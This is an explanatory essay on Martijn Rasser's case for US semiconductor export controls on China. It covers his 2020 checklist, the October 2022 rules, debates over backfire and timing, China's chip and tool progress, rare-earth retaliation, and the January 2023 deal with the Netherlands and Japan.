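# Martijn Rasser's case for semiconductor export controls on China

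## What Rasser asked of export controls in 2020, and what the October 2022 rules did

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software, knowledge or services abroad, or requires a licence to do so. On 7 October 2022 the United States used export controls to cut China off from the most advanced computer chips and from many of the machines that make them. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought this was the right policy. He had argued since 2020 that the United States and its allies should together restrict exports of what China could neither make nor buy elsewhere. The October 2022 rules covered goods of that kind, but the United States imposed them without its allies.

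Rasser worked on foreign emerging technologies and on weapons research at the CIA, according to a profile by ITIF, a Washington think tank. He then worked at an investment research firm and an AI startup. He was at CNAS from 2019 to 2023, according to Stackforce's career profile, and directed its technology and national security programme from 2021. He then moved to Datenna, which sells governments intelligence on China's economy and technology. He is now Vice President for Technology Leadership at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that advises on American competitiveness, according to its staff page.

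Kevin Wolf, who commented on Rasser's 2020 report and co-wrote his 2022 article on the new rules, ran export administration at the US Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. He is a partner at the law firm Akin, where he advises clients on export control law.

### A checklist from 2020

In *Rethinking Export Controls*, which CNAS published in December 2020, Rasser complained that Washington still ran its controls as if the United States owned most of the world's technology. The US share of global spending on research and development had fallen from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2018. It fell because other countries, above all China, had started spending much more, while US spending stayed near 3 percent of GDP. This matters because a ban works only if the buyer can't get the same thing elsewhere, and the number of other suppliers was growing.

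Research spending is a crude measure of that, because a country can do very little of the world's research and still be the only maker of a machine everyone needs. The Netherlands is in that position with the newest lithography tools, which print circuits onto chips with light. Rasser's figures on who makes what are more useful. South Korea had two-thirds of the market for memory chips. Asia had 80 percent of the world's contract chip factories and of its assembly and testing. A handful of American, Japanese and Dutch firms had nearly two-thirds of the market for chipmaking tools. Months earlier, in *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), he had put the three countries' share of the tool market at 90 percent. The figures may differ because the lower one counts only a few firms and the higher one counts whole countries. Either way, the United States could not cut China off from these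 tools by itself, but it had a decent chance with Japan and the Netherlands.

From this he drew three rules for future controls:

1. Work with allies. In most cases the United States should write and enforce controls jointly with the other democracies that lead in the technology, because it rarely has the clout to make a ban stick alone.
2. Raise the threshold. Washington should use a control only where the target has no other workable way to get the technology, and should aim it at indigenisation, meaning a country's effort to replace foreign technology with its own.
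3. Reframe the goal. Controls should protect chosen areas of American advantage, alongside public investment in research. They should not be a tactic for winning concessions, which is how he thought the Trump administration had often used them.

Rasser wanted export controls to target China's effort to build its own semiconductor industry, rather than particular Chinese companies. The United States usually restricted companies one at a time. The Trump administration had limited sales to the telecoms firm Huawei in 2019, and to the chipmaker SMIC the month Rasser's report came out. Rasser thought such controls were hard and costly to enforce, because most advanced technology has both civilian and military uses and several countries sell it. China's government also works to spread what one firm learns through the rest of the economy. His example was Chinese military aviation, which had acquired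 radars, avionics and composite materials through co-production and reverse engineering despite export controls on them.

To put Rasser's argument more bluntly than he did, a blacklist has to block every route by which a named company might get a chip. A control on the machines that any Chinese chipmaker would need has to stop only a few suppliers, whoever the customer is. The drawback is that it also affects customers with no military business. Rasser still supported some narrower rules. He wanted to keep controls on specific uses where human rights were at stake, and thought others could work if Washington drew them up with the relevant countries.

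### Six ways controls backfire

In 2020, Rasser thought Washington overused export controls, and his report describes at length six ways they hurt the country that imposes them.

The most familiar harm from export controls is lost sales, and Rasser's main example is satellites. American firms had about 75 percent of the world market before 1998, when new rules put satellites under the US regime for arms exports, known as ITAR. By 2012 they had less than half. Rasser wrote only that the rules "likely" impaired the industry, and the market-share figures call for some caution because they come from congressional testimony by the head of the satellite makers' trade association. Rasser also cited a survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces most controls on commercial goods. Of nearly 1,000 respondents, 35 percent reported losing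 space-related sales to export controls between 2009 and 2012. Those losses are self-reported too, but BIS had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

Customers also learn to do without American parts, a practice called designing out. Under one US rule, a foreign product is exempt from control if controlled American content makes up less than a set share of its value, typically 25 percent. A manufacturer can therefore get below the threshold by replacing American parts or inflating the price of everything else. Once the controls hit Huawei, it set out to build smartphones with no American chips. More awkwardly for Washington, firms in friendly countries were considering similar steps. On an earnings call in October 2020, Peter Wennink, chief executive of the Dutch lithography firm ASML, said the company was looking at non-American alternatives for its metrology tools, which take measurements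 during production. ASML was only looking, however, and Rasser granted that the complexity of chipmaking makes American technology hard to remove.

Export controls can also lead to backfilling, where foreign firms sell what American firms no longer may. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal policy for Congress, judged US limits on selling chipmaking tools to China ineffective, mainly because European and Japanese companies kept selling China equipment less than two generations behind the best on the market. This is the report's closest precedent for the 2022 controls, since the goods, the customer and the competitors were all much the same. Backfilling also occurred in the satellite industry, where foreign manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" spacecraft and often sold them for more than an American equivalent would fetch.

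Rasser relied more on single episodes to show two other drawbacks of export controls. The first is that controls hinder joint research with allies. In 2005, British officials seriously considered leaving the F-35 fighter programme because American rules kept them from data and source code. The second is that vague controls make planning difficult. After the Huawei restrictions, the memory-chip maker Micron waited for licence decisions, while several American competitors kept selling because their lawyers read the rules as not covering their products.

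The remaining drawback Rasser identified is that controls push the target to build its own technology faster. Yet his checklist called for controls aimed at indigenisation. These positions are consistent only if the technology is so hard to copy that extra effort achieves little. Rasser thought this was true of chips, because China had spent decades trying to make its own chips and jet engines with limited progress. He conceded that the attempt brings other benefits, including more research money, better technical education and discoveries with uses elsewhere. The risk of speeding up indigenisation is the weak point in his argument, and opponents of the 2022 rules raised it.

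### The October 2022 rules

By the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration had moved considerably closer to Rasser's position, whether or not he influenced it. In September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later a BIS press release announced rules that would limit China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips with military applications. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the legal text, was an interim final rule, which BIS put into force before taking comments.

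A chip factory, called a fab, coats a thin wafer of semiconductor material such as silicon, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etches the pattern to form transistors, which are tiny switches. A wafer can hold hundreds of chips, with billions of transistors in total. The process can take two months and thousands of steps, and one machine can cost more than a hundred million dollars, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase...* (2023) in the *American Journal of International Law*. Logic chips perform calculations, and memory chips store data.

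Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, divided the rules into five parts, covering AI chips, chipmaking tools, services, parts for Chinese toolmakers, and supercomputers. They stressed that Washington had already banned exports to China of anything designed for weapons, or that it knew would go into them, for decades. The October rules dealt with ordinary commercial goods that are also useful for designing weapons.

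These AI chips are the most powerful graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the chips can do many calculations at once, which training an AI model also requires. BIS required a licence to supply these AI chips to anyone in China and announced that it would deny applications by default.

These chips were hard to control because nobody made them in the United States. Nvidia designs its A100, the best GPU on sale until that autumn, in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. It could be shipped from there to Shanghai without passing through the United States, and no other government restricted its sale. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad. The rule applies if a chip is the direct product of American technology or software, or if the fab used American-made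 tools for any part of the work. A chip that meets either test falls under US law, and even a Taiwanese seller needs the US government's permission to ship it to China. Since every fab has at least some American equipment, Rasser and Wolf concluded that the rule covers every such GPU in the world.

This rule is much harder to avoid than the 25 percent rule. Reducing the value of the American parts doesn't help, because the rule depends on how the factory made the chip. To avoid it, a manufacturer has to equip a fab without American tools. That is a huge job, but the rule gives people a reason to start on it.

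The controls on chipmaking tools were narrower. They covered only equipment specific to advanced logic chips that had no foreign-made equivalent at the time, and they mainly affected two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. BIS did not control equipment specific to advanced memory. It also gave TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix one-year licences for their operations in China. It is less clear how far the tool controls reached abroad. The *American Journal of International Law* account lists chipmaking equipment among the foreign-made goods that the direct product rules could cover, whereas Rasser and Wolf treated Japanese and Dutch substitutes as something only those countries' governments could stop. Their reading is probably safer, given Wolf's old job.

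On services, BIS barred "US persons" from helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China without a licence. The term covers American companies and anyone with a US passport or green card. The ban covers maintaining and repairing machines, and even authorising a delivery of uncontrolled foreign equipment to an advanced Chinese fab. BIS relied on a power to stop Americans from supporting foreign weapons of mass destruction. The US government reasoned that helping China with advanced chips amounts to such support, because China's policy is to put civilian technology to military use. That reasoning is strained when applied to repairs at a commercial factory. Rasser and Wolf called this part a "quiet masterstroke" because it hit production lines that were already running. Chipmaking tools need constant attention. ASML and the Beijing toolmaker Naura pulled American staff off servicing and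 research soon after the announcement.

Three thresholds define the chips that count as advanced:

- For logic chips the line is the 16/14-nanometre generation or anything beyond it. The number once measured part of the transistor and is now mostly a name, with smaller numbers meaning more transistors in the same space.
- For NAND flash, the storage that keeps files when a phone is off, the line is 128 layers or more. Manufacturers stack the memory cells like floors in a building, so more layers hold more data on the same plot.
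- For DRAM, the working memory a computer uses while it runs, the line is a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the spacing between repeating lines on the chip, and tighter spacing packs in more memory.

The logic threshold marks a change in design as well as size. In older, planar transistors, the current runs through a flat channel. These leak at smaller sizes, so manufacturers turned the channel on its edge like a fin and wrapped the control gate around it (hence "finFET"). Rasser and Wolf described 16/14 nanometres as the last flat generation, which is slightly wrong. The rule applies to non-planar chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, as the law firm Thompson Hine's summary shows, so the restricted chips at that size already have fins. Rasser and Wolf are still right that a chipmaker that can't make finFETs can offer only limited computing power, which constrains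 both AI training and weapons design.

The rules on parts for Chinese toolmakers had the widest technical scope. BIS restricted exports of American components, software and technology for producing any kind of chipmaking equipment in China, old or new. It wanted to stop China from building its own replacements for the machines it could no longer buy. But foreign-made parts shipped from outside the United States stayed legal.

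The supercomputer rules used the direct product approach again. They covered foreign goods made with American technology or tools if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer or to any of 28 organisations that had provided high-performance computing for China's military.

### How the rules measure up to the checklist

The October 2022 rules appear to match Rasser's threshold for export controls. He and Wolf called chipmaking tools a chokepoint, meaning a necessary input that only a few suppliers make. China depended entirely on foreign suppliers for the tools behind advanced chips, and firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied 90 percent of them. The rules also targeted China's effort to build its own chip industry. Rasser and Wolf described the main aim of the manufacturing controls as freezing China's chipmaking where it stood. They argued that the existence of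 an advanced Chinese chip industry was a security risk, whoever its customers were. That argument will not persuade readers who think a threat requires an identifiable military user, and it apparently did not persuade the Dutch government.

Washington's goal had also changed. It was now trying to hold a lead and was not offering to trade the controls away. Two months earlier, President Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for American chip research, manufacturing and training. Rasser had wanted this kind of domestic investment alongside any controls.

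Rasser had put the allies at the top of his list. The administration had been talking to The Hague and Tokyo about chipmaking tools since Biden took office, but it issued the rules without an agreement, which weakened the rest of the design. Rasser and Wolf expected that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could produce substitutes for the restricted American tools within months, and that Chinese fabs might be buying them as early as 2023. Japanese and Dutch engineers could also still service machines that Americans were barred from servicing. Rasser's standard in 2020 was that a control makes sense only where the target has no other way to get the technology. Unless the allies joined, the tool controls would meet that standard for perhaps a year.

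Rasser still backed the October 2022 rules. This did not flatly contradict the 2020 report, which had called for allied participation only "in most cases", but the report had also warned that acting alone would speed up the removal of American technology from other countries' supply chains. In December 2022 he and Wolf still called that a realistic danger. They said the administration had taken a calculated risk, which they thought was worth taking because waiting looked worse.

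## Choosing when to act, and answering the warning of backfire

In December 2022, Rasser and Wolf published a defence of that October's rules, mainly of their timing. Nvidia had just released the H100, a big improvement on the A100, and China was expanding its chip industry with knowledge gained from American products. They argued that a delay would have given China more of these advanced chips and more of that knowledge. They then answered critics who thought the United States should have waited, or who expected the rules to backfire.

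### The case for waiting

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. In 2022 the compute for a model's final training run was doubling about every 10 months. If that trend held, a leading model in late 2025 would need about 12 times as much compute as one in late 2022, and a country that couldn't make the chips would depend on foreign suppliers that much more. A surprise ban in 2025 might then do far more damage than one in 2022, and Chinese companies would not have spent the three years preparing for it.

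The calculation is right, but it doesn't show when a ban should start. A ban that stays in force also benefits from the growth in compute needs, because a Chinese developer cut off in 2022 still needs 12 times the compute in 2025. Waiting adds only surprise, and it gives China three years to buy chips and tools, stockpile them and learn from them.

By 2022, export controls could no longer take China much by surprise. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the change to April 2018, when the United States stopped sales of American chips to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, he writes that the memory-chip maker YMTC responded in 2019, when more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers began working full-time to remove American technology from its production. No significant US control yet applied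 to YMTC. Rasser and Wolf left this campaign out of their article, but it supports their case better than the replies they gave.

They first replied that nobody can forecast the best moment to act. China hides its progress and joint research with Americans was dwindling, so forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend. They also thought the compute trend might break, because training had become so expensive that researchers had a strong incentive to find cheaper methods. They mentioned transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on one task for another, and hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. If such methods worked, the United States would have waited while its leverage shrank.

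Training did become cheaper, though mostly through more efficient deep learning rather than hybrids. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, a model that experts compared with OpenAI's. DeepSeek had trained it on far fewer and less advanced chips. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats DeepSeek as a sign that export controls may speed up Chinese innovation by making chips scarce.

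But efficiency doesn't make chips unimportant, because a developer with more chips can use the same savings to train a bigger model. Chinese companies still want them. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider the shortage of advanced production at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, a more immediate constraint than chip design.

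The gap in quality is large too. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that China's best AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of the best American one. In that testimony, *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) used Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans to project that the figure would fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027. Huawei's Ascend 960DT should now be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. That could make McGuire's projection too low, though an earlier release doesn't make the chip faster.

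The people who wanted to wait were right that compute would remain a source of leverage, but acting early probably didn't lose that leverage, as they had feared.

### Whether controls make China build faster

The more serious objection is that export controls help Chinese industry in a way subsidies could not. Ansgar Baums made this case in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). China set up a national chip fund in 2014 with roughly $20 billion and added $32 billion in 2019, but early results were poor because Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign equipment, which was better and cheaper. Once Washington blocked those purchases, local toolmakers had customers. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, adds that the new investment may go in directions the United States can't control.

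Rasser and Wolf accepted that the rules would strengthen Beijing's wish for independence, but replied that China "cannot will its way to autarky", or complete self-sufficiency. China had fallen well short of the targets it set in 2015, corruption had held the industry back, and it lacked components and skilled people. The new rules would worsen those shortages, and money alone would not fix them.

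Baums thought the controls had helped with corruption, because they made Xi Jinping impatient enough to order a crackdown. But his example is a set of investigations in the summer of 2022, so the October rules can't have caused them, though earlier controls might have.

Rasser had been more worried in 2020, when he warned in his CNAS report that the effort itself could make China more competitive in the long run. The two positions are compatible, since a country can fail to become self-sufficient and still end up with better engineers and stronger companies. But the 2022 reply answers only part of the objection. The controls would backfire if they made China a stronger competitor than it would otherwise have been, even if it never became self-sufficient, and Rasser had already said this could happen.

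### What China can make now

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML makes them. China has never been able to buy one. SMIC instead uses the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and it has to print the finest layers in several passes. The extra passes take longer and ruin more chips.

SMIC has still got further than the October 2022 rules intended. In 2023 it made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 phone, well past the rules' 16/14-nanometre threshold. Progress has been slower since then. McGuire said in November 2025 that China still couldn't make anything better than 7 nanometres at scale. *Hard Then, Harder Now* credits SMIC with 5-nanometre chips, but with a much lower yield (the share of chips that work) than TSMC gets at its own frontier. The 5-nanometre label may be generous, since Lee (2026),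 in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of Huawei's flagship phone processor and puts SMIC's newest process in the 7-nanometre class. The new process packs transistors more densely than before but is significantly less efficient than foreign equivalents.

By McGuire's count, China was two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and three in 2025. It was five behind in the chips it could make in whatever quantity it wanted. McGuire favours tighter controls, and a generation is an imprecise unit, but the 2026 teardown is consistent with his count.

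SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent of it from China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. This is weak evidence of progress at the frontier, because the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive named were controllers, specialty memory and power-management chips, not the processors used to train models.

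China's toolmakers have made the clearest gains. In 2023 they supplied 9.6 percent by value of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought, according to CSIS, though other estimates ran to about 15 percent. Their share was about 23 percent in 2025, according to Lee Hyung-doo (2026), in *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a South Korean news report that cites a Chinese analysis firm. By number of tools installed, the Chinese share was about 35 percent, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, as Wang (2026) also reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. The share is presumably higher by this measure because Chinese tools tend to be cheaper.

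The gains are uneven. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts Chinese firms' share of the 2025 world market at 10.2 percent for tools that etch and clean wafers, 9.8 percent for tools that deposit thin films on them, and 0.2 percent for lithography tools. McGuire estimated that a fab equipped entirely with Chinese tools could probably make only 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC, after seven years of trying to replace American technology, is aiming for 70 percent domestic tools and still depends on foreign ones for its advanced memory.

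### How much of this did the controls cause?

Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before the October 2022 rules. Allen traces the aim to a 2006 plan. A 2015 roadmap then set targets, including 30 percent domestic equipment for 20–14-nanometre production by 2025 and a Chinese EUV machine by 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

If the controls had set off the boom, research spending at Chinese toolmakers should have grown faster after them. Allen found that spending at the eight largest listed firms grew very fast from 2015 onwards, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the early controls of 2018–2020 made China want its own tools while leaving its firms free to hire American experts and buy American parts, and that the 2022 rules cut off that help. His other explanation is that Chinese fabs needed fewer local machines because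 they were buying so much foreign equipment ahead of future bans, but his data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The stockpiling also makes the recent jump in Chinese toolmakers' market share harder to interpret. China bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2024, McGuire said, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Purchases like that lower the Chinese toolmakers' share, so when they slow, the share rises even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before.

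However, nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, attributes the growth to AI investment and new memory factories as well as to import substitution. People in the industry give the controls more credit. In *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026), they told Yicai Global that the restrictions had sped up the industry's growth and had also drawn in so many firms that dozens now sell near-identical machines.

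Subsidies explain why Chinese toolmakers existed and had money, but not why Chinese fabs started buying from them, and Baums is persuasive on that point. But the change in buyers' behaviour began with ZTE and Huawei, so the October 2022 rules probably reinforced it more than they caused it. Rasser and Wolf have been right about autarky so far, and Rasser's 2020 warning has also come true.

### The Cold War precedent

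The precedent for these controls is CoCom, an informal committee that the United States ran with Japan and most of NATO from 1949 to 1994 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons from it: the list of banned goods keeps growing, the target finds ways around the controls, and the allies quarrel.

CoCom's controls leaked badly. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Soviet Union still couldn't do much with what it got, because managers had production quotas to meet and nothing to gain from trying new methods. At one chemical plant they made the British suppliers rewrite "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Chinese companies compete in world markets and are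 good at absorbing foreign technology, as they have shown in solar panels and batteries. If CoCom owed its success to Soviet incompetence, controls on China should work less well.

Solar panels and batteries are a poor test of export controls, though, because the United States never applied any to them. Allen draws the opposite lesson from these industries, that China made its greatest progress where nobody restricted it. McGuire adds that chipmaking tools are far harder to copy. There is also some evidence that the CoCom controls worked. A Pentagon official who ran them estimated in 1978 that those on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. A delay of that length would matter a great deal in AI.

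The study's most useful point about timing is that such regimes weaken with age. Rasser and Wolf were fairly confident about the next few years but said longer projections were difficult. If controls hold China back for a few years and then weaken, the United States has to use those years to get further ahead. Rasser had argued for this in 2020, when he asked for public research money alongside any controls.

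### Designing out American technology

Rasser and Wolf conceded the third objection, that the rules would encourage companies to design out US technology. Their only answer was diplomacy: US officials would have to persuade Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands, where attitudes to China were already hardening, that designing it out was unwise.

Chinese companies have reduced their reliance on the United States where they can. Huawei replaced Qualcomm's chips in the Mate 60 Pro, and Baums expected Qualcomm to sell 60 million fewer chipsets in 2024 as a result. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese fabs now also ask foreign toolmakers to keep US citizens out of their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States.

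Anyone else would find this much harder. A December 2024 rule extended US control to foreign tools that contain any American content or any chip made with American equipment. Every modern tool contains an advanced chip, so to escape that control a company would have to remove American technology from the entire chip supply chain. McGuire says only China is trying to do this. But the rule exempts 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so the companies best able to replace American parts have less reason to start.

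Toolmakers have moved production out of the United States. In 2016 the three largest American toolmakers sold China about 1.1 times as much equipment as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because they were shipping from factories in other countries. Allen's sources told him that firms originally did this to avoid controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. In 2020 the chief executive of KLA, which makes inspection tools, told investors that a new rule would affect what the company built in California. KLA also had plants in Israel and Singapore. Since then, KLA and Applied Materials have expanded in Singapore, and Lam Research has built its largest factory in Malaysia. Rasser had warned in 2020 that controls could push American firms abroad, but he and Wolf left this out of their 2022 list of risks.

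### Legacy chips and rare earths

Rasser and Wolf also thought Beijing might respond by trying to corner the market for legacy chips, the older types of around 28 nanometres used in cars, appliances and some weapons, by undercutting foreign makers on price. They said Chinese dominance of this market would be a major unintended consequence of the controls. As a remedy, they mentioned a bill to stop federal contractors from supplying the government with products containing chips from SMIC, YMTC or CXMT, another Chinese memory maker. The bill did not restrict purchases by private buyers or foreign governments.

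This forecast looks accurate. China made 34 percent of the world's legacy chips in 2023, and McGuire cites a projection of 47 percent by 2027, which would put it ahead of Taiwan. Almost 60 percent of the legacy fabs that opened between 2023 and 2025 were in China. It is less clear that this expansion is retaliation. Allen thinks China would have expanded its chip production massively whatever Washington did, and that the controls steered more of the money into older chips. American and allied firms also sold China the equipment, mostly legally.

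Rasser and Wolf's forecast on rare earths has proved much less accurate. In 2022 they thought China was unlikely to restrict exports because the step would be "highly escalatory". Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and missile guidance, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. Rasser already knew about the dependence, having noted in his 2020 report that each F-35 fighter needs 425 pounds of rare earths.

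In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the Trump administration, China began to require licences for seven rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets. In October it added five more, along with processing technology and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips under the foreign direct product rule. After trade talks, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The April licence requirements remain in force. A separate suspension of curbs on critical mineral exports to the United States ends on 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to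 US until January 2027* (2026).

In fairness to Rasser and Wolf, the rare-earth controls came two and a half years after the October 2022 rules, and tariffs provoked China at least as much. But the threat seems to have changed US chip policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted chip-design software and an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By August it had reversed both decisions, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. China had made export controls negotiable, although Rasser had not wanted them to be traded for concessions.

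This also exposes a gap in the argument about timing. Rasser and Wolf asked how soon China could replace American chips and tools, but not how soon the United States could replace Chinese rare earths or whether it should have begun doing so before October 2022.

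## Getting the Netherlands and Japan to join

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together controlled the supply of key chipmaking tools, but the October 2022 US export controls mainly restricted American firms. If Tokyo Electron and ASM International built substitutes as quickly as Rasser and Wolf expected, China would still get its machines, and Applied Materials and Lam Research would have lost the sales for nothing. Rasser had warned about this backfilling in 2020.

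ASM International and ASML are separate Dutch companies, although ASM International co-founded ASML with Philips in 1984. ASM International makes machines that deposit thin films on wafers. It competes with American toolmakers, so it could supply some of the equipment that Washington had banned them from selling to China. ASML's lithography machines have no American equivalent, so the Dutch government could also hold back Chinese fabs by restricting their export. Rasser and Wolf expected that Washington might ask for limits on ASML's older machines as well. Their article mistakenly calls these "direct ultraviolet" systems instead of deep ultraviolet (DUV) systems.

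### Why the two governments hesitated

The Dutch government had refused to let ASML send EUV machines to China since 2019, and it was willing to stop exports to military users. But the tools covered by the October rules mostly make commercial chips. Washington argued that these chips go into computers that engineers use to design weapons. Rasser and Wolf thought the Dutch government found this threat too indirect.

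The Dutch also had less existing law to rely on for restricting the tools covered by the October rules. EUV machines were already on an international control list, so the Netherlands only had to refuse a licence. The other tools were on no such list, so the Dutch would have had to control them on their own authority.

The Dutch companies also had revenue at stake. ASML got nearly 15 percent of its revenue from China, and its sales there had doubled between 2019 and 2021. ASM International got about 16 percent of its roughly $1.7 billion in revenue from China. It expected to lose 40 percent of those sales because of the American rules, or about $110 million, which was 6 percent of its total revenue. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the fear of backfilling, since a company about to take over its American rivals' customers would be unlikely to predict a fall in sales. The danger from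 ASM International was probably less immediate than Rasser and Wolf suggested.

Japan seemed more sympathetic, but Rasser and Wolf thought it had no incentive to join unless the Dutch did. They didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that Nikon competes with ASML in DUV lithography, so under a Japanese ban without a Dutch one, Nikon would have lost its Chinese customers to ASML.

The Dutch response was cautious. Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, said the Netherlands would not simply accept the American restrictions, but acknowledged "justified worries", according to Reuters' *Netherlands won't summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*. She had also told an interviewer that the country should not understate its own importance or give away its bargaining room. An MP doubted that it had much bargaining room, since it was already in talks with Japan and the United States,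 according to the Tweede Kamer's record of parliamentary questions on 22 November 2022, *Vragen Koekkoek* (2022).

ASML's chief executive was blunter, saying the company "has already sacrificed", according to Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022). He presumably meant its lost EUV sales. Anna-Alexandra Marhold, who teaches international economic law at Leiden, argued in Universiteit Leiden's *Anna-Alexandra Marhold in Dutch newspaper NRC* (2023) that restrictions on ASML would most likely break World Trade Organization rules and that China would contest the restrictions.

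### What might persuade them

Rasser and Wolf wanted Washington to share more of its intelligence on what China was doing with advanced computing. There was a good precedent. In July 2019 White House officials showed a classified report to Mark Rutte, then Dutch prime minister, who afterwards agreed to stop the EUV exports, according to the Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*. But EUV was the easier case, because the machines were so advanced and the legal power to block them already existed.

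They also thought it helped that the United States had restricted its own toolmakers first, because this showed that it had "skin in the game" and was not asking the Dutch to bear a cost it had avoided. The argument works better for ASM International, which has American competitors, than for ASML, which would be giving up sales no American firm had ever had.

Their third suggestion was to assure the two Dutch companies that orders from new American fabs would more than replace those they lost in China. The CHIPS and Science Act had set aside $39 billion in subsidies for such fabs. But a chipmaker that moves a planned fab from Taiwan to Arizona buys the same number of ASML machines, so the companies gain only if the subsidies lead to fabs that nobody would otherwise have built.

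A commentary in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* on 27 November 2022 made a moral argument instead. CNAS listed it without an author, as *Export Controls Give ASML and the Netherlands an Opportunity to Lead* (2022), so it can't be credited to Rasser. The commentary said ASML's profits conflicted with its commitment to human rights, because Chinese companies use its machines to make chips for state surveillance and weapons. It added that ASML and ASM International could keep most of their Chinese sales even if the Netherlands adopted the American controls.

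Rasser made a similar point about surveillance under his own name in January 2023, when he told Pieter Haeck of POLITICO that ASML's equipment could help China make fairly advanced chips that "feed into weapon development programs and surveillance capabilities". He wanted the Dutch to match the American controls and expected a deal that month (Haeck 2023, *The Dutch Get Ensnared in US-China Chips Fight*).

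### Engineers without American passports

Even a complete ban on new machines would leave the ones already in Chinese fabs, which is why Rasser and Wolf valued the limits on "US persons" so highly. They wrote that much of China's technological progress came from foreign-born scientists, engineers and executives who were US persons. The limits made these people choose between continuing their work in China and complying with American law.

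But the limits did not cover the many skilled engineers at Tokyo Electron and ASM International who are not US persons. To stop them, their own governments would have had to extend their "catch-all" powers to advanced chips, as Washington had. These powers let a state forbid its citizens to help with weapons of mass destruction. Rasser and Wolf thought that getting the allies to extend them was "a bridge too far" and that nobody was discussing it with the allies. Yet they also said the controls' long-term effectiveness depended on it, which is a serious problem for their case because they did not expect it to happen.

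### The deal of January 2023

Rasser's forecast proved right in late January 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls on chipmaking tools. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* concludes that the U.S. decision to act alone was "a major diplomatic gamble" that succeeded but could have "backfired disastrously" if the two countries had filled the gaps in the Chinese market.

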